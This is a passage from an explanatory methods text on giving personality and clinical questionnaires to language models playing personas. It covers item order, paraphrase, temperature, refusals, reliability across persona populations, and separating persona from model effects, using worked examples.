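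Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because in the later experiment the models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, including those with the highest scores. But the interviewer asked about it only after the seventh item. A model that sees the whole form at once can recognize it before answering, while a model given one item at a time may not recognize it until later. A tester could check this by naming the questionnaire at the start and still giving one item at a time. If the scores then fell to zero, recognition would be responsible.

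When a model takes a test in character, it is usually better to give each item in a new chat, so that each answer depends only on the persona text and that item. Putting the whole questionnaire in one prompt is cheaper and closer to what a person sees on paper, and it suits a tester who wants to know how the model fills in forms. Running both formats on a few characters shows whether the choice matters for the model being tested.

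Giving the items one by one in a continuing conversation is a compromise, since the model can see what it has already said but not the items still to come. Scores can then also depend on when in the conversation the test is given. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had models play patients in a nine-exchange conversation with a neutral listener and gave them an eating disorder questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges. Scores rose slightly over the conversation in four of five models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

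### Item order and paraphrase

The largest study of these effects is PERSIST, reported by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. It covers more than two million responses from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models a 44-item Big Five inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, one item at a time in a continuing conversation. They repeated this in 250 random orders at temperature 0.

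Changing only the order of the questions changed the answers. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 for the same question across runs, on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answers 5 in nine runs out of ten and 4 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. That variation is small for a single question, and a trait's average will usually vary less, but it is still more than one would like from reordering alone.

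The order of the items can have this effect only because earlier answers stay in the conversation, so starting a new chat for each item removes the effect. New chats also made the smaller models much more consistent, but the four models above 50 billion parameters were more consistent when earlier answers were kept.

Starting new chats doesn't stop changes in wording from affecting the answers. Tosato and colleagues had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question and checked them by hand. Paraphrasing produced more variation than reordering in the four large models, but the difference wasn't significant in the smaller ones. The researchers also rewrote the items to suit a chatbot, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as with the originals, so confusion over questions about human life isn't the only cause of the variation.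 The rewritten items may measure a different trait, though, because a pessimistic way of writing is not the same as depression.

Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about older models, though the two studies differ less in their data than in their conclusions. They combined five instructions, five versions of the items, ten languages, five kinds of answer label and two answer orders into 2,500 settings, and concluded that GPT-3.5 was reliable. Its trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across settings, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. But the human figures measure how much people differ from one another, which is a lenient standard for one model answering the same questions in different formats. The model's figures are also for whole traits, so averaging has already removed some of the noise.

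In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 gave outlying results in 77 of the 2,500 settings, nearly all of them in Arabic or Chinese with numbered answers where 1 stood for the strongest agreement. The model probably confused the direction of the scale. A model that reversed the scale throughout would turn Gandhi's agreeableness score of 4.76 into 1.24, just below Voldemort's 1.28. Testers can guard against this by using words as answers, or by giving the test with the scale in both directions and checking that the scores agree.

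A more detailed character doesn't reliably make the answers steadier. In PERSIST, a Buddhist monk's answers varied less than those of the baseline assistant persona, and the answers of a character with schizophrenia varied more. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency could be a sign of a misaligned persona. But erratic answers might also be part of a faithful portrayal, since disorganized thinking is a symptom of schizophrenia. The assistant's answers might also vary little because its scores are close to the end of the scale, a possibility that Tosato and colleagues raise for large models.

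### Temperature and repeats

Temperature 0 suits an experiment on prompts, as in PERSIST, because almost any change in the answers must then come from the prompt. Repeating an identical prompt at that setting adds little. A tester who wants to know what users would see should use the product's normal temperature and repeat each item. Plisiecki and colleagues kept a temperature of 1.0 because random noise weakens the correlations between items, so any shared pattern that remains is more convincing.

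Models that reason in writing before they answer need more repeats. Tosato and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning at a temperature of 0.6 and found more variation with reasoning, in Claude and DeepSeek as well as in smaller models. In most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models, the probability of the chosen answer was also higher with reasoning. A model may produce a different argument in each run and then assign a high probability to whichever answer follows from it, so a high probability in one run is not a good reason to skip repeats.

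Repeating a test can't show whether the model portrays the character accurately. Haase and colleagues used five published cases of eating disorders for which they knew the patient's real questionnaire score, and ran each condition about 50 times. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the answer was the same in every run. Yet all six models, on average, exaggerated the patients' symptoms. The patient with the mildest case had a real score of 2.64 out of 6, but the models' average scores for her ranged from 4.08 to 5.37.

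### Refusals

A refusal can be the clearest sign of who is answering. In the first round of PsAIch, Claude repeatedly declined the client role, said it had no feelings for the questionnaires to measure, and turned the conversation back to the user's wellbeing. Claude therefore has no anxiety score to compare with Gemini's, but its refusals show that the framing that turned ChatGPT into an anxious client did not move Claude out of its assistant persona.

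The three large studies deal with unusable answers differently. Plisiecki and colleagues treat them as missing. In PERSIST, one invalid answer voids the whole run, which leaves only complete runs but can discard a lot of data. If 1% of answers were invalid, independently of one another, a 44-item inventory would lose 36% of its runs. The remaining runs would be those in which the model complied with every item, and these may not be typical for a cruel or suicidal character.

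In one of Khadangi and colleagues' boundary-frame sessions, the model declined all seven GAD-7 items, and their data file recorded this as a zero. They excluded the zero from the averages but kept the session in the count of models that recognized the test. They were right to exclude it, because zero is the healthiest score and would have counted a refusal as a report of no anxiety.

When a model takes a test in character, the tester should count its refusals for each item and each character, and compare them with its refusals when no character is assigned. If the model answers the item "I insult people" as Gandhi but refuses it as Soprano, the average of Soprano's remaining items will make him look too mild.

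### Which comparison to run without the character

Persona removal deletes the character from the prompt and leaves the rest unchanged, which gives the model's no-persona default. This may not be enough, because defaults can differ widely between models. When Haase and colleagues gave models an eating disorder questionnaire without a persona, scores covered nearly the full range from 0 to 6. Some of that spread could come from the models interpreting "you" differently, but whatever the cause, there was no common baseline for measuring the exaggeration.

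They therefore added a healthy character, and her scores stayed close to the bottom of the scale in the four models that played her. The models don't give symptoms to everyone they play, so the exaggeration must have something to do with how they portray eating disorders, which the no-persona default couldn't have shown.

Comparing the character's answers with those the model gives when the persona is removed shows how far the character has moved the model from its assistant persona. A comparison with an ordinary character's answers shows how the model affects any character it plays. Testers should run both comparisons if they can. Replacing the character with "You are a helpful assistant" explicitly assigns the assistant persona, so it is a separate condition, and its results shouldn't be reported under "no persona".

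Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to avoid the problem by looking inside the network. They argue that questionnaires confuse performed personas with a model's own dispositions. For each trait, they prompt the model to show it, to avoid it and to do neither, and average the network's internal activations in each case. A second model rates the replies that show or avoid the trait, from 0 to 100. The estimate for the neutral prompt is

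$$\hat{s} = s_{\text{neg}} + c\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}}), \qquad c = \frac{\langle v_n, v_p\rangle}{\langle v_p, v_p\rangle}$$

where $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$ are the average ratings, $v_p$ is the step from the trait-avoiding activations to the trait-showing ones, and $v_n$ is the step from the trait-avoiding activations to the neutral ones. If the two sets of replies rate 90 and 20, and the neutral activations lie 60% of the way along, the score is 62.

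Ma and colleagues found that these estimates changed less with the wording than questionnaire scores did. But their neutral prompt still brings out the assistant persona in a post-trained model, so the method may only measure the no-persona default more consistently.

### A minimum record

The most useful thing to publish is the complete prompt for one item, exactly as the model received it, including any earlier conversation. With the settings below, it lets a reader work out which respondent the test was addressed to. The entries are for an imaginary test of Soprano.

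| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, provider and dates of the runs; reasoning off |
| Respondent | Tony Soprano describing himself; persona text in the system prompt |
| Frame | anonymous survey, no interviewer, no earlier conversation |
| Items | 50 Big Five items in their published wording, plus two paraphrases of each |
| Presentation | one item per new chat, so no item order |
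| Answers | five options in words, with the order reversed in half the runs |
| Sampling | temperature 1.0, 20 runs of each wording |
| Unusable answers | treated as missing; refusals counted by item and character |
| Recognition | model asked to name the questionnaire in separate runs |
| Comparisons | same prompt without the persona text; same prompt with an ordinary character |

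## What reliability figures describe when the respondents are personas

Cronbach's alpha cannot be calculated from Llama's answers as Tony Soprano alone, even if the record is complete, because alpha compares variances across respondents and Soprano is one respondent. Factor analysis, which is used to find a few underlying dimensions that explain the correlations among many items, also requires multiple respondents.

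Running a model repeatedly without a persona gives little variation to analyse. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five inventory with no persona, and most items got the same answer every time at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Like most researchers in this field, they then had each model answer in the role of many different people. They also ask whether GPT-4 is one individual who answers a little differently each time, or a population from which each prompt draws a member. Computing alpha over personas assumes that it is a population, even when researchers don't state this.

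That choice determines what the coefficient can show. If one model plays many personas, the scored answer of persona *p* to item *i* is roughly

$$x_{pi} = a_i + m + \lambda_i\theta_p + e_{pi}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the trait level that the model gives the persona, $m$ is whatever the model adds to everyone it plays, and the other terms are as before. Since $m$ is the same for every respondent, it drops out of every variance and every correlation. A model that makes all its characters half a point kinder has exactly the same alpha as one that doesn't, as long as no score hits the end of the scale.

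The choice of personas affects the reliability coefficient. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in the trait. If those differences have a variance of 0.40 in one set of personas and noise adds 0.10, the reliability is 0.80. If the tester switches to a set of very similar personas whose trait variance is 0.05, the reliability falls to 0.33, even though the model, the items and the amount of noise are the same.

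### Fifty biographies and 1,250 respondents

In July 2023, Serapio-García and colleagues introduced the design that later studies of this kind followed. They took 50 biographies from a dataset of chatbot dialogues and combined each with five introductory phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and five wordings of the answer scale. They counted each of the 1,250 combinations as one respondent. For each combination, the model answered a 300-item Big Five inventory, a 44-item one and 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity, so the researchers could correlate one test with another. In the current version of the study, 18 models each gave over half a million answers this way.

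To pass, a model needed an alpha of at least 0.70 on each trait, along with two similar indices. Its scores on the two inventories had to correlate at 0.60 or more for the same trait. That correlation also had to exceed the correlations between different traits by an average of at least 0.40, since otherwise the inventories might agree only because all the trait scores correlate with one another.

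| Model | Alpha, lowest to highest trait | Correlation between inventories | Margin over other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 70B, base model | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The larger post-trained models also reproduced many of the relations that psychologists find in people. Conscientious people tend to value achievement, conformity and security, and among Flan-PaLM 540B's respondents, conscientiousness correlated with these values at 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. But these correlations only compare questionnaires with other questionnaires, all answered by the same model from the same prompts. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this problem and also compared the questionnaire results with social media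 posts that the models wrote in character.

The results indicate that GPT-4o, given a few lines about a person, produces a Big Five profile that is internally consistent, distinct from other people's profiles and similar on a second inventory. Llama 2's base model can't do this with the same biographies, but its post-trained version mostly can. These results don't measure GPT-4o's own agreeableness.

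The sample also contains only 50 distinct personas, each repeated 25 times with different wording. If one version of the answer scale leads the model to rate every persona more favorably, scores on all the agreeableness items rise together, and this shared rise increases alpha, the measure of internal consistency. A few personas may also account for much of the variation, such as one who is "usually very shy" and another who likes to blame other people. In an appendix, Serapio-García and colleagues concede that their sample lacks the random individual variation that factor analysis needs. They still ran an exploratory factor analysis, and in the two best models over 72% of items loaded on the expected trait.

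A longer test also raises alpha. Each trait in the long inventory has 60 items, so an average correlation of about 0.07 between items is enough for an alpha of 0.81, the lowest figure for Llama 2-Chat 70B.

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 under a new title, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. Its abstract limits the main finding to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), describes a validated test framework that measures the synthetic personality of 18 models. A reader could easily take that to mean 18 respondents, although each model played 1,250 respondents.

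### The same model with two casts

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) tests, almost by accident, what happens to reliability coefficients when the model stays the same and the personas change. The researchers set out to repeat a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. That study led to the HEXACO model, which has six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

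In the new version, GPT-4 wrote 310 biographies with occupations matched to the census of England and Wales, then rated each person on the adjectives. Six factors described the ratings badly, and three of them had a negative alpha, which means that their adjectives did not vary together. Mercer and colleagues tried solutions with five to twelve factors and preferred the one with ten, which had the highest average alpha, 0.73. Its alphas ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, and choosing the best of eight solutions inflates the average somewhat. In this solution, Emotionality split into three factors, one of which was little more than a contrast between "womanly" and "gentlemanlike".

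Mercer and colleagues had another set of 310 personas, for which the prompt asked GPT-4 for a "profession" instead of an "occupation". This produced 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and 83 different jobs in all, compared with 272 in the census-based set. The best solution now had eight factors, with an average alpha of 0.66, and honesty-humility was no longer among them. They think this happened because GPT-4, when asked for one negative fact about each person, supplied mild ones such as bad time management, which left no dishonest people in the sample and so no differences in honesty to measure. All the personas gave the same answer for 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "untrustworthy", compared with only seven adjectives in the census-based set.

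If a dishonesty factor depends on how someone asked for the biographies, it is a property of the biographies. An experiment that kept the same personas but changed the model supports the same conclusion. Mercer and colleagues gave the census-based personas a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire on four models and correlated the results with GPT-4's adjective ratings. They can be compared by absolute correlation, since the signs depend only on how each factor is labelled. The average was 0.77 for GPT-4 itself, 0.75 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.71 for Microsoft's Phi-4, but only 0.22 for the small Llama 3.2. Three of the models therefore largely agreed on which personas were more honest or more outgoing. Phi-4's agreement is weaker evidence than Claude's because its training drew on GPT-4. The correlations also can't show whether one model made all 310 personas seem nicer than the others did.

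### Two questions to ask of a borrowed test

Sühr and colleagues object to something more basic than the choice of personas. Before psychologists use a test on a new group of people, they ask two questions about it. Does the test relate answers to the trait in the same way in the new group? And does the trait relate to other traits as it should? Correlations between inventories, like those of Serapio-García and colleagues, bear on the second. The first is the question of measurement invariance. In symbols, it requires

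$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of answers $x$, $w$ is the level of the trait and $v$ is the group. Once the trait level is known, knowing whether the respondent is a person or a model's character should say nothing more about the answers.

Sühr and colleagues first tested whether models without a persona agree with both a statement and its opposite. They reversed the reverse-keyed items as usual, then subtracted the average score on those items from the average on the ordinary ones. The difference is near zero for an unbiased respondent, and it averaged near zero among roughly a million people who had taken the same 50-item inventory online. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias exceeded that of 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Soprano's four answers from the Mini-IPIP, all "disagree",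 give −2 on the same measure.

They then had each model answer the 60-item inventory as 100 different personas, and tested whether the answers fit the structure found in people's answers. The measure of fit below has a maximum of 1, and psychologists usually want at least 0.95. The facets are narrower traits within each of the five broad ones, such as sociability within extraversion. These figures are for runs in which the model could see its earlier answers.

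| Respondents | Average alpha | Fit, five traits | Fit, three facets in each trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 personas played by Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 100 personas played by GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 100 personas played by GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| people | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Llama 2's personas have a higher alpha than people do and the worst fit to the five traits. This can happen because alpha is calculated for one trait at a time. Suppose a language model sorts its characters only into good ones, who are kind, tidy, calm and curious, and bad ones, who are none of these. The kindness items then correlate with each other, and so do the tidiness items, so every trait gets an excellent alpha although the model is using a single dimension. A high alpha is evidence of a distinct trait only if the answers first fit a statistical model with distinct traits, and these personas'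 answers did not.

The case is strong, though perhaps less decisive than Sühr and colleagues suggest. The human answers also fall below 0.95, and the five-trait figure for people comes from a different inventory. A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items, which tends to make any statistical model fit worse. The last column is probably the fairest comparison, because allowing for facets brings the human answers close to an acceptable fit but leaves GPT-4's at 0.55. All three language models date from 2023.

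Serapio-García and colleagues argue that they didn't need to check the factor structure because their scores passed the other tests. That seems right for some purposes. The required margin over other traits would expose a model that only sorts people into good and bad, and it did expose GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has alphas around 0.9 in their study but a margin of only 0.28. Checks like these are probably enough for a tester who wants to know whether a model makes Gandhi more agreeable than Voldemort. But comparing a character with real people also requires measurement invariance. Without it, we can't tell whether Soprano's 2.7 is low for a man of his age, however consistently Llama produces it.

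### Personas that are too consistent

The personas of GPT-4 and Llama 2 were more consistent than people, as were those in the study by Mercer and colleagues. In that study, adjectives correlated with their factors at up to 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the 2004 study. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, suggest that something other than better measurement explains this consistency.

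Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 of that person's answers, covering country, circumstances and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other survey questions as that person, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. The participants had answered these questions too, so the researchers could measure how well the 31 listed answers predict people's other answers and how well they predict the models' answers.

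| Part of the variance in answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the listed attributes | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

All the figures are in units of the variance among people, so the human column adds up to 1. For people, the list leaves out most of what affects their answers, including personal history, mood that day and mistakes in filling in the form. For the models, it covers nearly everything that affects the answers, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination.

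Even the small variation that the personas' listed attributes don't explain, 0.147, may be mostly noise. When 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini personas answered the same questions three times each, their answers varied from run to run by 0.098 in the same units, or two-thirds as much. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples and a simple regression misses some effects of combined attributes. Still, it suggests that the personas have little individual personality beyond the listed attributes, and repeating the questions won't reveal more.

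The models also tended to rely on whichever attribute sounded most like the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether children should learn obedience, a single line about following rules accounted for 67% of what the persona predicted about its answers. Together, the attributes produced more variation in its answers than there is among real people's answers. If models treat personality items the same way, a persona described as shy will give shy answers to all the extraversion items, and alpha will be high because one word in the prompt determined every answer. Suchecki and Florès studied attitudes, so this is an extrapolation, but it would explain why simulated respondents get higher reliability coefficients than real ones.

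The repeated runs also illustrate that reliable answers can be inaccurate. Stable differences between personas accounted for 82.5% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's repeated answers, which would be a respectable figure for a human test. Yet its answers correlated at only 0.26 with those of the people on whom the personas were based. A regression that used the personas' attributes and was trained on other people's answers reached a correlation of 0.44.

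### Why more biography doesn't produce the person

An obvious remedy is to tell the model more. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how far that goes, using predictions that earlier studies had released. They split the answer of person *p* to item *i* on occasion *t* into four parts:

$$y_{pit} = \mu_i + u_p + v_{pi} + e_{pit}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average human answer to the item, $u_p$ is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, $v_{pi}$ is what is particular to this person on this item, and $e_{pit}$ is noise. Someone may like jazz and dislike cilantro more than most people do, and $v_{pi}$ includes both preferences.

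Much of the accuracy that such studies report comes from $\mu_i$, the average answer to each item. If most people oppose a policy, a model that predicts opposition will often be right about a given person without any information about them. Ahn and colleagues compared the models with a rule that predicts the average answer for everybody, and the rule scored higher in all four datasets. After they subtracted the item averages, the models' predictions explained 1.8% to 10.8% of the differences between people.

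Noise isn't the main reason the model predicts individual answers poorly. In one dataset, about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. Of the variance around the item averages, 38.8% was noise, 6.4% was the person's general tendency and 54.8% was specific to the combination of person and item. The model recovered about a tenth of that last part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of it.

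More detailed personas helped a little. In a set of 18 studies, GPT-4.1's answers explained 0.10% of the differences between people with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with a full record of earlier surveys. A regression trained on the same records and on other people's answers to the question explained 9.00%, so the records contained more useful information than the model extracted, though still not much. Ahn and colleagues point out that a persona describes someone in general, so it can help with a particular item only if something in it relates to that item. The model explained more of the differences on questions about support for policies, but they can't tell whether the personas lacked the facts relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use them.

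Training a model on people's answers raised the typical spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the trained model recovered less than half as much of what was particular to each person as it had before. Variety is useful, but a model can produce the right amount of it and still assign it to the wrong people. This matters for attempts to make simulated samples more varied. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) builds personas from interviews designed to bring out personality, and reports more human-like variety in the resulting scores and some success in predicting behaviour.

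These findings matter most for studies that use personas as stand-ins for particular people, where a high alpha is no evidence that the personas answer as those people would. The problem is smaller for trait scores, which average over items, so part of what is peculiar to one item cancels out. The model in the repeated survey also did better on general tendencies, recovering about a third of them. Tony Soprano is fictional, so there are no real answers against which to check Llama's.

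### Naming the population

Researchers who report a reliability coefficient should describe the population they computed it over. For personas, that means how many characters there were, where their biographies came from, how many wordings each character received and which model played them. "The Big Five inventory is reliable for GPT-4o" gives only the model. A better version would be: "Alpha for agreeableness was 0.97 across 1,250 profiles (50 biographies in 25 wordings each), all played by GPT-4o."

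Alpha is also worth computing separately for each wording, so that copies of a biography don't count as extra people, and again with a second set of biographies from another source. If alpha drops sharply with the second set, the first figure depended on the choice of biographies. Biographies written by the tested model need particular care, since the model may have built in the consistency that the test then measures.

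A reliability coefficient describes differences between models only if the respondents are models. Zierahn and colleagues address that case, asking whether Big Five inventories capture differences between models. Traits that are hard to tell apart across models can still be clearly distinct across the characters one model plays, as they were across GPT-4o's 50 biographies.

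## Separating the character's share of a score from the model's

Llama's agreeableness score of 2.7 as Tony Soprano may reflect both the character and the model. To separate the two, a tester needs at least two models playing the same characters. With Llama alone, even across many characters, the tester can't detect anything the model adds to every character's score.

An experiment in which every model plays every character, with the same items and settings, has a crossed design. It lets the tester break a score into parts:

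$$y_{pmr} = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_m + \gamma_{pm} + \varepsilon_{pmr}$$

Here $y_{pmr}$ is the score of character *p* played by model *m* in run *r*, and the grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all characters and models. The persona effect $\alpha_p$ is how far character *p*'s average over all models is from $\mu$, and the model effect $\beta_m$ is how far model *m*'s average over all characters is from $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{pm}$ is specific to one pairing of character and model, as when a model plays most characters accurately but softens mob bosses. The last term is noise, which changes from run to run.

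With only one model, A, every score contains the sum $\mu + \beta_A$, and more data from A can't separate the two terms. The tester also can't separate $\alpha_p$ from $\gamma_{pA}$, so a mild score for Soprano could mean that the character is mild or that A plays a harsh character mildly. The tester also needs to run each pairing of character and model more than once to distinguish the interaction from noise.

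Model effects measure only how the models in the experiment differ from one another. If all of them make every character half a point too kind, the grand mean rises by half a point but no model's effect changes.

### Two models and three characters

In an invented example, a tester writes descriptions of a villain, a clerk and a nurse. People who read the descriptions rate the characters' agreeableness at 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the tester uses these ratings as targets. Two models then take the inventory as each character, enough times for the noise to average out.

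| Character | Target | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Clerk | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Nurse | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

The grand mean is 3.3. The persona effects are −1.1 for the villain, 0 for the clerk and +1.1 for the nurse, and the model effects are −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B. From these effects alone, A's villain should score 3.3 − 1.1 − 0.2 = 2.0. The actual score is 1.7, so the interaction for that pairing is −0.3. The interaction is +0.3 for B's villain and A's nurse, −0.3 for B's nurse and zero for both clerks.

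To get shares of variance, the tester squares each effect and adds up the squares over all six scores:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{persona} &= 2\,(1.1^2 + 0^2 + 1.1^2) = 4.84\\
\text{model} &= 3\,(0.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.24\\
\text{interaction} &= 4\,(0.3^2) = 0.36
\end{aligned}
$$

The total is 5.44, so the persona share is 89%, the model share 4% and the interaction share 7%. The choice of model can still matter for individual characters, even though the last two shares are small. B's villain scores 1.2 points above his target, and B's nurse scores slightly below hers.

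### How strongly a model pulls its characters

B's errors have a pattern. The villain and the clerk come out too agreeable and the nurse not quite agreeable enough, as if something were drawing all three toward a point between the clerk and the nurse. A simple way to describe this is to treat each score as a weighted average of the character's target *t* and a default level *d*:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,t + \lambda d$$

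The model reproduces the target exactly when λ is 0 and gives its default score for every character when λ is 1. The score plotted against the target is a straight line with slope 1 − λ, so the tester can calculate λ from the scores. The target rises by 3.0 from the villain to the nurse. A's score rises by 2.8, a slope of 0.93, which makes λ about 0.07. B's score rises by 1.6, a slope of 0.53, which makes λ about 0.47.

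The clerk's score then gives the implied default:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad 3.1 &= 0.933 \times 3.0 + 0.067\,d, & d &= 4.5\\
\text{B:}\quad 3.5 &= 0.533 \times 3.0 + 0.467\,d, & d &= 4.07
\end{aligned}
$$

So the default has almost as much weight as the character in B's scores, even though the persona share in this experiment is 89%.

Suppose the tester replaces the cast with three office workers whose targets are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, while the models keep the same λ and *d*. A's scores become 2.91, 3.10 and 3.29, and B's become 3.39, 3.50 and 3.61.

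| Cast | Persona share | Model share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain, clerk and nurse | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Three office workers | 26% | 72% | 2% |

The models behave exactly as before, but their share of the variance has risen from 4% to 72% because the new characters barely differ from one another. A share of variance therefore depends on which characters and models were tested. "The persona explains 89% of the score" means little without a description of the personas, and a tester could get almost any percentage by choosing more extreme or milder ones.

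A large persona share also doesn't rule out a strong pull. If the tester replaced A with a second copy of B, the model and interaction shares would fall to zero and the persona share would be 100%, but the villain would still score 2.7 instead of 1.5. The shares don't reflect a pull common to all the models, so the tester should also report each model's scores next to the targets.

The target scores have to come from outside the experiment. People who know a character can fill in the inventory about him, and in a clinical test the character can be a published case with a known score, as in the eating disorder study by Haase and colleagues. Without either, the tester can use each character's average score across the models instead. That shows which models shift the scores more than others, but not how far all the models' scores are from the character's own.

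Three characters are enough to fit a line but too few to check whether the relationship is linear. A model might play clerks and nurses perfectly and make only villains too mild, and a single λ would describe that model badly. With a dozen characters spread over the scale, the tester can plot scores against targets and see whether the relationship is curved.

### A default or the middle of the scale

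Some human respondents avoid strong answers, whatever the question. A model with the same habit would also raise its villains' scores and lower its nurses' scores, so its λ would be above zero even if the assistant persona had not influenced the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, this habit would give an implied default of about 3.

B's implied default is 4.07, so a preference for the middle can't fully explain its scores. The tester can measure B's no-persona default. If the measured default is about 4.1, the pull plausibly comes from the assistant persona. If it is 3.2 or 4.9, something else is probably involved, such as a habit of making fictional people nice.

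A's implied default of 4.5 is much less trustworthy, because the direction of a weak pull is hard to estimate. If A's nurse had scored 4.4 instead of 4.5, A's implied default would have dropped to 3.7. The same change in the score of B's nurse would have lowered B's implied default only from 4.07 to 3.93.

A character whose target score lies between the middle of the scale and the model's default gives a more direct test. Suppose B plays a librarian with a target of 3.5. A pull toward B's default of 4.07 would raise her score to about 3.8, and an equally strong pull toward the middle, 3, would lower it to about 3.3. The test needs a trait on which the model's default is well away from the middle. Agreeableness usually qualifies, since most assistants give themselves high scores for it.

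### Seven models and three levels of ADHD

In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues had seven models play adults with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and also answer with no persona. They worded each persona in three ways and ran every combination of model, persona and wording 50 times. In each run, the model described a typical workday and filled in a real 12-item ADHD questionnaire, with total scores from 0 to 36.

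The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in these scores, the model for 0.3%, the wording of the persona for 0.5%, and other sources for the remaining 6.8%. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues conclude that persona expression generalizes across models.

The choice of personas makes a high persona share almost inevitable. The three personas scored 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 on average, covering most of the scale. Their descriptions also list symptoms such as distraction, restlessness and unfinished projects, so a model can answer many questions about ADHD from the prompt. This setup is a fair test of whether models follow a detailed description, and all seven did. But it doesn't show how large the model's share would be for characters who differ less or whose descriptions leave more open.

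The averages for individual models show differences that the 0.3% conceals:

| Model | No persona | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 31.3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 25.8 |

The moderate persona scored 15.7 on Claude and 22.1 on GPT OSS, a gap of more than a sixth of the scale. But GPT OSS scored below Claude on the other two personas, so much of this gap cancels out in the model effect, which averages over all three personas.

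The researchers include no interaction term in their analysis, so such differences end up in the remaining 6.8%. They interpret that remainder as fluctuation between identical runs, but some of it is systematic. Across all seven models' averages for the three assigned personas, the interaction between persona and model is about four times as large as the model effect. The prompt's wording also interacts with the persona. Moderate symptoms produced an average score of 15.1 when the prompt gave them as ratings out of 7 and 21.1 when it described them in words, but for high symptoms the ratings produced the higher score.

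The no-persona column allows a rough check for a pull toward the default. Llama has the narrowest range of the seven models, from 2.3 to 25.8, but its default of 16.5 is so close to the middle of the scale, 18, that the two explanations predict nearly the same scores. DeepSeek is a better test because its default is only 7.9. If that default pulled its characters' scores down, its high persona should score lower than other models' high personas, but it scores 30.7, the second highest of the seven. DeepSeek therefore shows no sign of a pull on this questionnaire, though Llama may still have one.

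The model's share was larger in the workday stories. When three language models rated the stories for signs of ADHD, the persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance and the model for 2.6%.

### An older meaning of "persona effect"

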